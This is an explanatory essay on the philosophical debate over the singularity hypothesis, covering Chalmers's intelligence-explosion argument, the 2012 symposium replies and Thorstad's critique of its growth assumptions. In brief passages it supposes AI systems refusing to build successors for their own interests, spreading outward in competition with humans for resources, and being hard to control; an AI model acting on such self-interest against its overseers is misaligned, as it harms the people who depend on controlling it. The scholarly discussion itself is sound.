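# Philosophers on the singularity hypothesis: Chalmers, his critics and the defenders

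## Chalmers's 2010 argument for an intelligence explosion

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate, for a sustained period, until it far surpasses humans. In this process, called an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI designs a more capable successor, which then does the same. The idea dates from the 1960s, but academic philosophers gave it little attention until 2010, when David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, recast it as an argument with explicit premises so that opponents would have to say which premise they rejected.

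The statistician I. J. Good published the original argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". In the fuller quotation on the reading site Bookmate, he adds the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

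In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) spells out a step that Good left implicit. A machine more intelligent than humans is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, then that machine can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

Good was an eminent academic, but few readers appreciated his article. According to Chalmers, the discussion took place in internet forums, popular books and workshops run by the independent Singularity Institute, and the idea's speculative flavour perhaps kept academics away. Exceptions included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and Stanford in 2000. Academics no longer neglect the idea. *The window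 for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September 2026 that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

### The speed explosion

The word "singularity" came from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge in 1983, and people have used it for anything from unpredictable technological change to a point at which intelligence becomes infinite. Chalmers uses it only for Good's loop, whether or not anything becomes infinite. The infinite version belongs to a separate idea, the speed explosion, which he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and to a short statement by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, also estimated dates for steps toward it, with self-improving AI arriving between 1991 and 2045.

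Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AI systems do the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast and finish the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

In hyperbolic growth, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, here four years, and speed reaches infinity at the end of it. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If speed doubled every two years, it would rise fourfold in four years and about a thousandfold in twenty, but it would be finite on every date.

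Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard equation for both cases, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is capability, k is a constant and r sets how strongly present capability feeds further growth. Growth is exponential when r = 1 and hyperbolic when r > 1. The speed explosion fits the equation with r = 2. Its curve, 4/(4 − t), equals 1 at the start, 2 after two years, 4 after three years and 8 after three and a half, exactly when the doublings occur.

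Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A hyperbola may describe part of the process well and then stop fitting as the process nears a limit. Chalmers likewise accepts that physics sets limits, and adds that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them.

Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a system that does the same thinking faster is not more intelligent. If a machine needs two years of its own subjective time to build another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and the pattern never stops, both quantities pass every finite level within four years. This happens only because speed keeps increasing. At constant speed, a 10% gain in intelligence every two years is exponential growth with a doubling time of about fourteen and a half years.

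### Three premises and a rider

Chalmers uses AI to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Equivalence: people will build AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
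3. Amplification: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

Hence there will be AI++ before too long. Every line carries the rider "absent defeaters".

Chalmers deliberately keeps the time limits loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, although he thought "within years" a reasonable guess for the later steps. Taking thirty years to get from AI to AI+ and thirty more to reach AI++ would be consistent with all three premises. The argument neither requires nor establishes that the explosion would happen within weeks.

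A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly empty if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater. Even so, it can be unclear whether a shortage of resources stops a system from using its ability to design a successor or means that the system never had that ability. Chalmers noted this and thought it mattered little for his purposes, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants a forecast, since a defender can classify each shortage as a defeater and keep the conclusion while no superintelligence appears.

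Two arguments support the equivalence premise. One relies on brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument is that the brain is a machine (a system of parts that obey laws), that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. Philosophers had attacked every step. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that any computer could emulate human thought, while John Searle and Ned Block argued that an emulation might work perfectly and still have no mind.

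Chalmers sidesteps most of these objections. An AI need not be a conventional computer, so if Penrose is right that the brain relies on nonalgorithmic quantum processes, engineers can try to build systems that rely on them too. In reply to Searle and Block, Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour alone, because machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. He sees little evidence for the remaining objection, that nonphysical processes help to run the brain and nobody can reproduce them, but he considers the question open.

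The other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. An opponent can answer that intelligence evolved through extraordinary luck, or through a history too complex for anyone to repeat. Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case.

The extension premise depends on how the first AI is produced. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks extendible because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Artificial evolution and direct programming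 look extendible for similar reasons.

An extendible method leads to AI+ almost by definition. The premise therefore depends on the claim that AI will come from such a method, or at least that a non-extendible method will soon help people find one, as emulated brains on fast hardware might. To deny this, an opponent would have to hold that human intelligence is at the limit of what can exist or of what humans can create, which would be an odd coincidence. This premise looks the safest of the three, and Chalmers's list of extendible methods includes machine learning, the method behind the language models of the 2020s.

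### The induction and the proportionality thesis

The amplification premise relies on Good's loop, and Chalmers defends it by mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, human or artificial, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. One system is significantly more intelligent than another if the difference is at least δ. At each later step, AIₙ creates AIₙ₊₁, a system significantly more intelligent than itself. If every AIₙ does this, the sequence never stops, and enough gains of at least δ add up to AI++.

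Chalmers's induction requires every AIₙ to be able to create a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ. He assumes that AIₙ, being significantly more intelligent than its creator, AIₙ₋₁, can create a system significantly more intelligent than anything AIₙ₋₁ can create. AIₙ is itself one of the things AIₙ₋₁ can create, so the new system must exceed AIₙ by at least δ. The assumption must hold at every n; the other steps of the induction are definitions or arithmetic.

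The assumption rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He describes the thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps the most promising target for opponents. It could fail, he says, if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on.

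The table compares that run with a steady 10% gain and with a milder decline in which each gain is 95% of the previous one. The figures are multiples of the starting intelligence.

| Generations | 10% every time | Each gain 95% of the last | Each gain half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 49 | 106.7 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
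| Without end | no limit | 7.0 | 1.2 |

A steady 10% gain per generation passes a hundred times the starting point in the 49th generation. If each gain is half the one before, the total levels off at about 21% with compounding, or 20% by simple addition. Both sequences begin with a 10% improvement, and in both every machine builds a better one, so Good's reasoning as he wrote it fits either. The middle column is more worrying for a defender because it is hard to tell from steady growth after five generations, yet it levels off at seven times the starting point.

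Chalmers needed the thesis to hold only within one class of systems, for one value of δ, and over as many generations as superintelligence requires. A hundredfold increase, his illustrative threshold, takes 49 generations at 10% each but only seven if each generation doubles the last. Nobody knows whether a hundredfold increase on any scale matches the gap between a mouse and a human. Whether the thesis holds also depends on the scale, because steady 10% gains on one scale become equal additions on its logarithm, where the percentage gains shrink. Chalmers therefore admitted only scales that agree reasonably well with intuitive judgements of intelligence, so the thesis depends on a measure that nobody has yet specified.

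Chalmers supported this premise mainly with a plausibility argument. He argued that gains of 10% in intellectual capacities should lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and hence to gains of well over 10% in the next generation. Even among humans, he wrote, the modest difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. The example suggests that a little more ability can produce a much better design, but it compares two people at one moment, and the induction requires greater ability to keep producing comparable improvements in design across dozens of generations. Thorstad (2024) attacks this support directly in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Chalmers (2012) had earlier replied, in *The singularity*, to a symposium of 26 commentaries on his article, some of which engaged with it in detail while others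 took the subject in other directions.

Even if we grant proportionality, the induction establishes a sequence of steps but not when they will occur. To get "soon after", Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so the later steps will take less time than the first. If the generation time (the time one round of the loop takes) stays at two years, 49 generations take 98 years, which barely counts as "within decades". If it starts at two years and halves each round, they take less than four years.

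### The argument without "intelligence"

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that a scale made for humans extends to machines. Chalmers therefore restated the argument in terms of two particular capacities, G and H. G, for example programming ability, amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are better, in at least the same proportion, at creating systems that have it. H, for example a specific reasoning ability, is a capacity that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. If people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, then absent defeaters G will explode, and H with it.

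The formal version makes "in proportion" exact. Write G(x) for the amount of the capacity that system x has, and G′(x) for the highest value of G among the systems that x is able to create. Chalmers requires that whenever system a has more G than system b,

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

Let δ be G(AI₁)/G(AI₀). AI₁ has δ times the G of AI₀, so the best system it can create has at least δ times the G of the best system AI₀ could create. G(AI₂) is therefore at least δ times G(AI₁), and the same minimum ratio holds for each later generation, so a hundredfold increase in G takes at most log_δ 100 generations, rounded up. Successive increases of 10%, 5% and 2.5% break the condition immediately, because AI₁ has 1.1 times the G of AI₀ but its best successor has only 1.05 times the G of AI₁.

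The link from G to H is weaker. A high enough level of G must bring any level of H within reach, but H need not grow as fast as G. If a hundredfold gain in H required a thousandfold gain in G, it would take 73 generations of 10% growth in G, rather than the 49 needed if H kept pace. Chalmers thought that the ability to do science was a better candidate for H than happiness. But he suggested that a system good at design may be able to create happy systems without being happy itself.

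The objection that intelligence is not one thing does not apply to this version. Proportionality is no easier to defend, however, because the inequality above is the same thesis applied to a named skill. But researchers could try to measure whether a 10% better programmer builds a 10% better successor, which they could hardly do for intelligence in general.

### What could stand in the way

Chalmers grouped the possible obstacles to an explosion by the part of the argument they challenge. Structural obstacles would prevent any interesting capacity from amplifying itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or the gains might diminish with each generation. He thought the first unlikely because evolution would have had to reach the limit only recently, and he answered the second with his arguments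 for his first two premises. He called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but replied that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

Progress might also stall at a local peak, where every small change makes a system worse. Chalmers replied that the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions, and so an enormous number of paths upward. Designers can also jump to a promising region some distance away, which a process of small steps cannot do.

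If there were a correlation obstacle, the self-amplifying capacity would grow without improving other capacities. Programming ability, for example, might explode while the ability to solve scientific or social problems did not improve. Chalmers treated the strength of the correlations between such capacities as an open question, but suspected that enough of them would hold to make any explosion an interesting one.

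Chalmers considered manifestation obstacles, which he called defeaters, the most serious group. Some are situational, such as disasters or a lack of resources. He conceded that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or something else they need, but he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. Other defeaters are motivational, and he thought these were the most likely. People may not want to create AI+, or may forbid it. AI+ systems may decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they see that successors would not serve their interests. A single AI+ that greatly valued creating systems more intelligent than itself could overcome this obstacle if it came first, but other AI+ systems might restrain it if it came later.

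Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point about preventing AI+. Their consensus was that the American government would not try to stop it, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. This is slight evidence against the obstacle he ranked highest.

### Forecasts of 2010 and views since

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at over one-half. This was more cautious than the forecasts he listed. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky a singularity by 2021 (a forecast he later dropped), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers distrusted estimates that extrapolated hardware trends. He thought software was the biggest bottleneck,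 because no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

Chalmers has since changed his mind about the pace. In WashU's *Q&A*, an interview ahead of a talk on whether ChatGPT can think, he described language models as the first systems for which a comparison with human-level intelligence was a serious question. He went further in *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* (Hayes and Chalmers, 2026), a podcast conversation with the broadcaster Chris Hayes, saying that AI had moved much faster than he expected and was already at least as good as an average human at many things, including mathematics, coding and writing. His 2010 definition set the bar for AI at the average human, so the equivalence premise has come true, or nearly, about fourteen years before the end of the period in which he would have found that surprising.

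Chalmers also gave hardware a larger role in AI's progress than he had in 2010. He told Hayes that the neural network that started the current boom in 2012 had much the same architecture as earlier ones, and that the big difference was computing power. Asked whether AI would equal or surpass the best humans at many tasks, he answered "definitely yes". He called the risks enormous, starting with the difficulty of controlling systems more intelligent than people. Neither man discussed AI designing its own successors, so the amplification premise still rests on his 2010 case for it.

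## Objections in the 2012 symposium and Chalmers's replies

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's article, devoted two special issues to it in 2012. In *Introduction*, the guest editor, Awret (2012), recalls that he and Chalmers settled on the plan at a party during a consciousness conference in Tucson. He then gathered responses from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and others.

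Chalmers received 26 commentaries and sorted them roughly by attitude. Four firmly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were firmly sceptical. (These add up to 25 because he did not place the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote about consciousness.) The counts do not measure expert opinion overall, because the editor invited some contributors and others chose to write, and only about a dozen dealt mainly with whether AI or a singularity will happen.

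Chalmers tried to make sceptics name the premise they rejected, but by his own account he only partly succeeded. Of the seven firm sceptics, only the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, the AI researcher Drew McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky engaged with his arguments in detail.

### Whether people can build human-level AI

Three of the firm sceptics thought that intelligence was more than information processing and that AI would lack some essential part of it. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought the missing part was understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thought it was a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn thought it was culture. Greenfield also denied that the brain is computational. According to Awret, she accepted that replacing neurons one by one with artificial parts was conceivable but thought the idea meaningless in practice.

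Chalmers replied that his argument never equates intelligence with information processing, and that anyone who thinks intelligence is understanding can write "understanding" into every premise. This substitution works well enough in the first two premises. In the third, it adds the assumption that systems with more understanding are proportionately better at building systems that understand, which Chalmers did not separately support. He also replied to the objection about bodies and culture, saying that engineers could give an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain's surroundings along with the brain, though this would take more computing power.

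Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon, and that artificial evolution may need more complexity than anyone can supply. Chalmers replied that his time limit was loose, a matter of centuries. He allowed one century to simulate individual cells and their connections well, another for the remaining structure inside neurons and the brain's overall architecture, and a third for the body and its environment, though he admitted these were "seat-of-the-pants estimates". On evolution, he noted that engineers need not repeat the history that led to humans, because a quite different route could also produce an intelligent system.

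In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who were sympathetic to the singularity, found a subtler problem with the argument from evolution. Suppose that human-level intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that our existence may be very weak evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve, because everyone able to ask the question lives on a planet where it did evolve.

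How weak depends on an unsettled question about reasoning from one's own existence, which they illustrate with an example. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers who exist. You would be certain to be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but would have only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Tails has a hundred times as many, which cancels the advantage of heads and makes the odds even.

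If we treat ourselves as a random sample from all evolved intelligent beings, the self-sampling assumption alone makes our existence no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, because every such being comes from a planet where evolution succeeded. Adding the self-indication assumption favours easy evolution by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Someone who accepts it should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve, even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as probable as easy evolution. Shulman and Bostrom concede that some readers will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation.

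Animals outside the human line provide better evidence, since we would exist whether or not they were clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved memory and tool use. Crows did too, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. But the wormlike ancestor already had a nervous system, which evolved only once and may have required extraordinary luck, and no other surviving species has reached human-level intelligence.

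Even if intelligence evolved easily, repeating the process on computers would take a great deal of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second, so simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. They say ordinary computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century of progress would add only about fifteen of the missing twenty-one powers of ten. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but nobody knew whether this would reduce the computation needed by five powers of ten or twenty-five.

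Chalmers largely conceded the point. He was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption, but he made the argument from evolution secondary and rested the equivalence premise mainly on brain emulation. The language models that he now compares with average humans came from machine learning, without emulating a brain or rerunning evolution. The objections to both of his arguments therefore matter less to the premise than they did in 2012.

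Bringsjord based his objection on the theory of computation. An ordinary computer can solve only the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in principle. A super-Turing system could solve others. By Chalmers's account, Bringsjord argued that a Turing-level system can never create a super-Turing one, so ordinary AI cannot lead to AI++. He also argued that humans are super-Turing systems, which would rule out even human-level AI.

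Chalmers replied that intelligence varies enormously within a single class of computation. If humans are Turing-level systems, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that any human is near the top of the class. AI++ could therefore also be a Turing-level system. If humans are super-Turing systems, Chalmers's earlier answer to Penrose applies, and engineers could try to use the same natural processes. An AI could also manipulate such processes in the world around it, whatever the limits of its own program. The first reply is enough to defeat Bringsjord's main argument, because it does not depend on disputed physics.

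### Whether the gains would continue

McDermott objected to the amplification premise, the step from AI+ to AI++. As Chalmers quotes him, he called the argument unsound because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the one before, "will reach a limit". Chalmers's own series of increases of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on is of this kind and levels off about 21% above the starting point.

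Chalmers answered that his definitions rule out McDermott's series of halving gains, because each system must exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount, δ. The series fails this test at its second step. The reply is logically correct, since endless gains of at least δ eventually pass any level. But the definition does not show that AI systems will keep making such gains. In McDermott's series they eventually stop producing successors that are better by δ, and Chalmers's induction gives no reason to think that our world is different. Chalmers accepted that critics could question the premise that these gains continue, and said only that McDermott's formal point gave them no reason to.

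McDermott also argued that no method of building AI can be extended without limit. According to Awret, McDermott considered hardware breakthroughs too discontinuous and unpredictable to guarantee steady improvement. Chalmers replied that he needed extendible methods only for the step from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. After that, he expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. This is plausible, but it assumes that the systems' ability to find new methods grows at least as fast as the difficulty of finding them.

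Chalmers admitted that he had no conclusive argument that AI++ is possible. But he argued that even if evolution had come close to exhausting what computation allows, speed and numbers alone could produce something close to AI++. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog.

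Five years is about 158 million seconds, so hundreds of such minds working in parallel would have to run about 158 million times faster than people to do five years' work in one second. That takes a little over 27 doublings of speed, or about 55 years at one doubling every two years. But the Manhattan Project also had to build factories and produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking does not make a factory run faster. The fallback is therefore strongest for work that needs only thought, such as mathematics. In using it, Chalmers also concedes something to McDermott, because he had treated speed and intelligence as independent in 2010.

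### Whether the conclusion matters

The three mild sceptics mostly did not challenge the premises. In *The mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Dennett read the 2010 article as a kind of mystery story and wrote mainly about consciousness. According to Chalmers, Dennett's one concrete objection to the explosion argument was that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on humans that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion on it would still be enormously significant. But Dennett's objection does more damage to the induction than Chalmers allowed, because the induction also needs a measure on which gains stay proportionate, and a measure that matters to people need not have that property.

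The economist Robin Hanson accepted all three premises but thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting. He argued that humanity's collective abilities already exceed those of our ancestors 100,000 years ago by as much as those ancestors' abilities exceeded a mouse's. He expected existing trends to produce another such increase within a few centuries, so reaching the conclusion required no special argument about AI. These trends include the Flynn effect, a rise in average IQ scores of about three points per decade.

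Chalmers answered that three points per decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ but not AI++. He added that Hanson gave no argument for the enormous acceleration that his view required. This is unfair to Hanson, who argued from earlier accelerations in growth. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012), another contribution to the symposium, quotes Hanson's earlier work as showing that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Another jump of similar size could make it double every month or even every week. Two past jumps are weak evidence for a third, but they concern the output of whole societies, which is easier to measure than the intelligence of one machine.

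Jesse Prinz used Bostrom's simulation argument against Chalmers's conclusion. If superintelligent beings are likely to arise, they will probably create far more simulated people than there are unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated. Prinz suggested that our creators would destroy us before we could build AI++ and threaten them, which would make a catastrophe, one of Chalmers's defeaters, predictable. Chalmers replied that superintelligent scientists would probably run millions of simulations unobserved and collect the statistics afterwards, with safeguards that left them little to fear from anyone inside.

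Prinz also thought that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might end humanity before a singularity occurred. Chalmers was content to claim that there will be a singularity absent defeaters, which include such disasters. This condition protects his argument from the objection, but it also means that Prinz could be right about the future without contradicting him.

### Whether anyone would notice

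Two of the four firm supporters were AI researchers with their own formal theories. Jürgen Schmidhuber said that AI research was close to its goal, thanks to his Gödel machines, which are programs designed to rewrite their own code once they have proved that the change is an improvement. Chalmers advised some caution about researchers who make bold claims for their own frameworks, and noted that working versions lagged far behind the theory.

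Hutter was more interested in who would notice an explosion than in whether it would happen. He compared outsiders, ordinary biological humans, with insiders, software minds living in a simulated world. If the computers became ever more efficient without using more matter, outsiders could for a while record the insiders' activities and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. The insiders would also have good reason to compress their information, which would look like random noise if the compression were perfect. If the computers spread outward instead, outsiders would have to compete with them for resources and would soon have nowhere to flee.

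Insiders might notice nothing either, because if extra computing power speeds up their minds and their surroundings equally, life feels the same to them and only the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra power goes into adding more individuals, no individual becomes more intelligent, although the society as a whole might. Although Chalmers counted Hutter as a firm supporter, Hutter thought an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms.

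Chalmers was more inclined to think that people would notice. Outsiders would probably see some external effects, and an outward explosion might include a brief period of contact, or sudden death. Insiders could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up, and better algorithms would change the quality of thought as well as its pace.

Hutter also showed that whether intelligence appears to explode depends on the scale used to measure it. He favoured a formal measure that averages an agent's performance over all possible environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. It runs from zero to one, so intelligence has a ceiling. In chess, for example, if perfect play scores 1 and successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the gains shrink towards zero. If we instead measure the same programs by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, they score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score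 goes to infinity as play approaches perfection. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible for chess, but he doubted that humans are near the ceiling in the far richer real world. He concluded that machines much more intelligent than people are plausible, but that it is unclear whether their arrival should be called an intelligence explosion.

### The superteacher

A teacher in the audience at Berkeley noted to Chalmers that Good's reasoning about designing machines might apply equally to teaching people. Chalmers developed this into a parody of Good's argument. He defined a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, who could produce better ones still. There would then "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, which would leave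 present-day education far behind.

Hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion, although people have been training teachers for centuries. Chalmers criticized the parody on two grounds: it is far from clear that ordinary training can produce a superteacher at all, and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The limits of the human brain may also shrink the gains. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can reply that AI designers, unlike teachers, can replace the hardware and rewrite the learning algorithm. This difference removes one cause of diminishing returns. But Good's wording fits both cases equally well, so any reason to expect an explosion from AI but not from teaching has to come from facts about AI design that he did not supply.

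The most important of these facts is whether the proportionality thesis holds. Chalmers called it "a mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the thesis or on the structure of the space of possible intelligences. This is slightly overstated, since Awret reports that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander had argued that gains in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. Still, nobody in the symposium examined the growth assumption at length; Thorstad did so in 2024.

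## Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, sets aside most of what earlier critics disputed, granting for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes the defenders' next expectation, that intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

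Thorstad takes his definition from the editors of a 2012 anthology. A singularity hypothesis is the claim that a particular quantity will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity Thorstad uses is the general intelligence of self-improving AI.

Growth in intelligence is "accelerating" in one sense if intelligence gains more units each year than the year before, as it does in exponential growth. In a stricter sense, the percentage gain must also keep rising, which requires faster-than-exponential growth, such as hyperbolic. Thorstad's paper covers both senses, although he notes that exponential growth can be too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, for example, a thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years.

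Thorstad used the stricter meaning in an October 2025 podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. He complained that some people now defend a "weak" hypothesis with neither acceleration nor machines far beyond the human level. Chalmers never needed growth faster than exponential, but he kept the claim that machines would go far beyond the human level, so the complaint does not apply to him. Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, treats a rise within months or years as characteristic of the hypothesis, but Chalmers allowed decades for each step.

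The growth must also last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. It is actually about eight billion in 2026, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad begins with the burden of proof. He calls a claim extraordinary if it starts with a low probability, and such a claim needs strong evidence to be believed. Suppose you give the singularity hypothesis a 1% chance and then find evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The probability rises only to about 9%. By January 2018, the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, had published a similar argument that machine design might well show the diminishing returns found in chess, so believers in a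 singularity had to explain why it would not. The principle is sound, but it does not settle how low the starting probability should be, and Thorstad gives no number. His other four reasons have to justify a low starting probability.

The second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. For every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so each dollar bought roughly half as much growth. Computer chips are the closest comparison to AI. Engineers kept Moore's law going, doubling hardware capacity about every two years, but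 by 2014 each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971.

The drug figures are the weakest of the three, because regulators also demanded more testing over those decades. The declines range from about twofold to more than fortyfold, and none of them is for AI research. But if research productivity fell by just 5% per generation, only about 8% of it would be left after the 49 generations that Chalmers's hundredfold gain takes at 10% each.

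Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would also face diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them. He concedes that human researchers struggle partly because there is so much to learn, and that AI copes with this much better. His argument seems right, although growth can accelerate despite diminishing returns if research effort rises fast enough.

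The third reason is bottlenecks. Suppose that engineers can speed up steps that take nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time, but not the remaining tenth. If the improvable part runs ten times faster, the whole algorithm runs 5.3 times faster. If that part runs a hundred times faster, the whole runs 9.2 times faster, and no further improvement to that part can make the whole more than ten times faster. Thorstad expects similar limits in the physical world, because better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient. However, the tenfold limit applies only while the slow step remains, and a better design may eliminate that step.

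Fourth, Thorstad points to physical constraints. Packing more transistors into a chip makes it harder to power without overheating. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so quantum effects start to interfere. These facts are good evidence that one way of improving computers is running out, but they don't show how far above human intelligence the final limit lies. Chalmers had already accepted that there is a limit.

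The last reason is that large increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in performance. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He makes the same point with transistors. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to transistor count, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

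### Linear or exponential?

The chess and Go results use Elo ratings, and Ord argues that this choice of scale produces the straight line. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of one beating the other. Every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. A program that gained 400 points per decade would improve linearly in Elo but exponentially in strength, and Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better. He says overall measures of AI progress have the same problem.

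Ord's point removes much of the support that the game results gave Thorstad. It equally undermines the use of an exponential curve as proof of an explosion, since taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line. Chalmers recognized in 2010 that his argument depended on the scale. The choice between strength and Elo matters for exponential growth, but it cannot remove the infinity in hyperbolic growth, because if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm.

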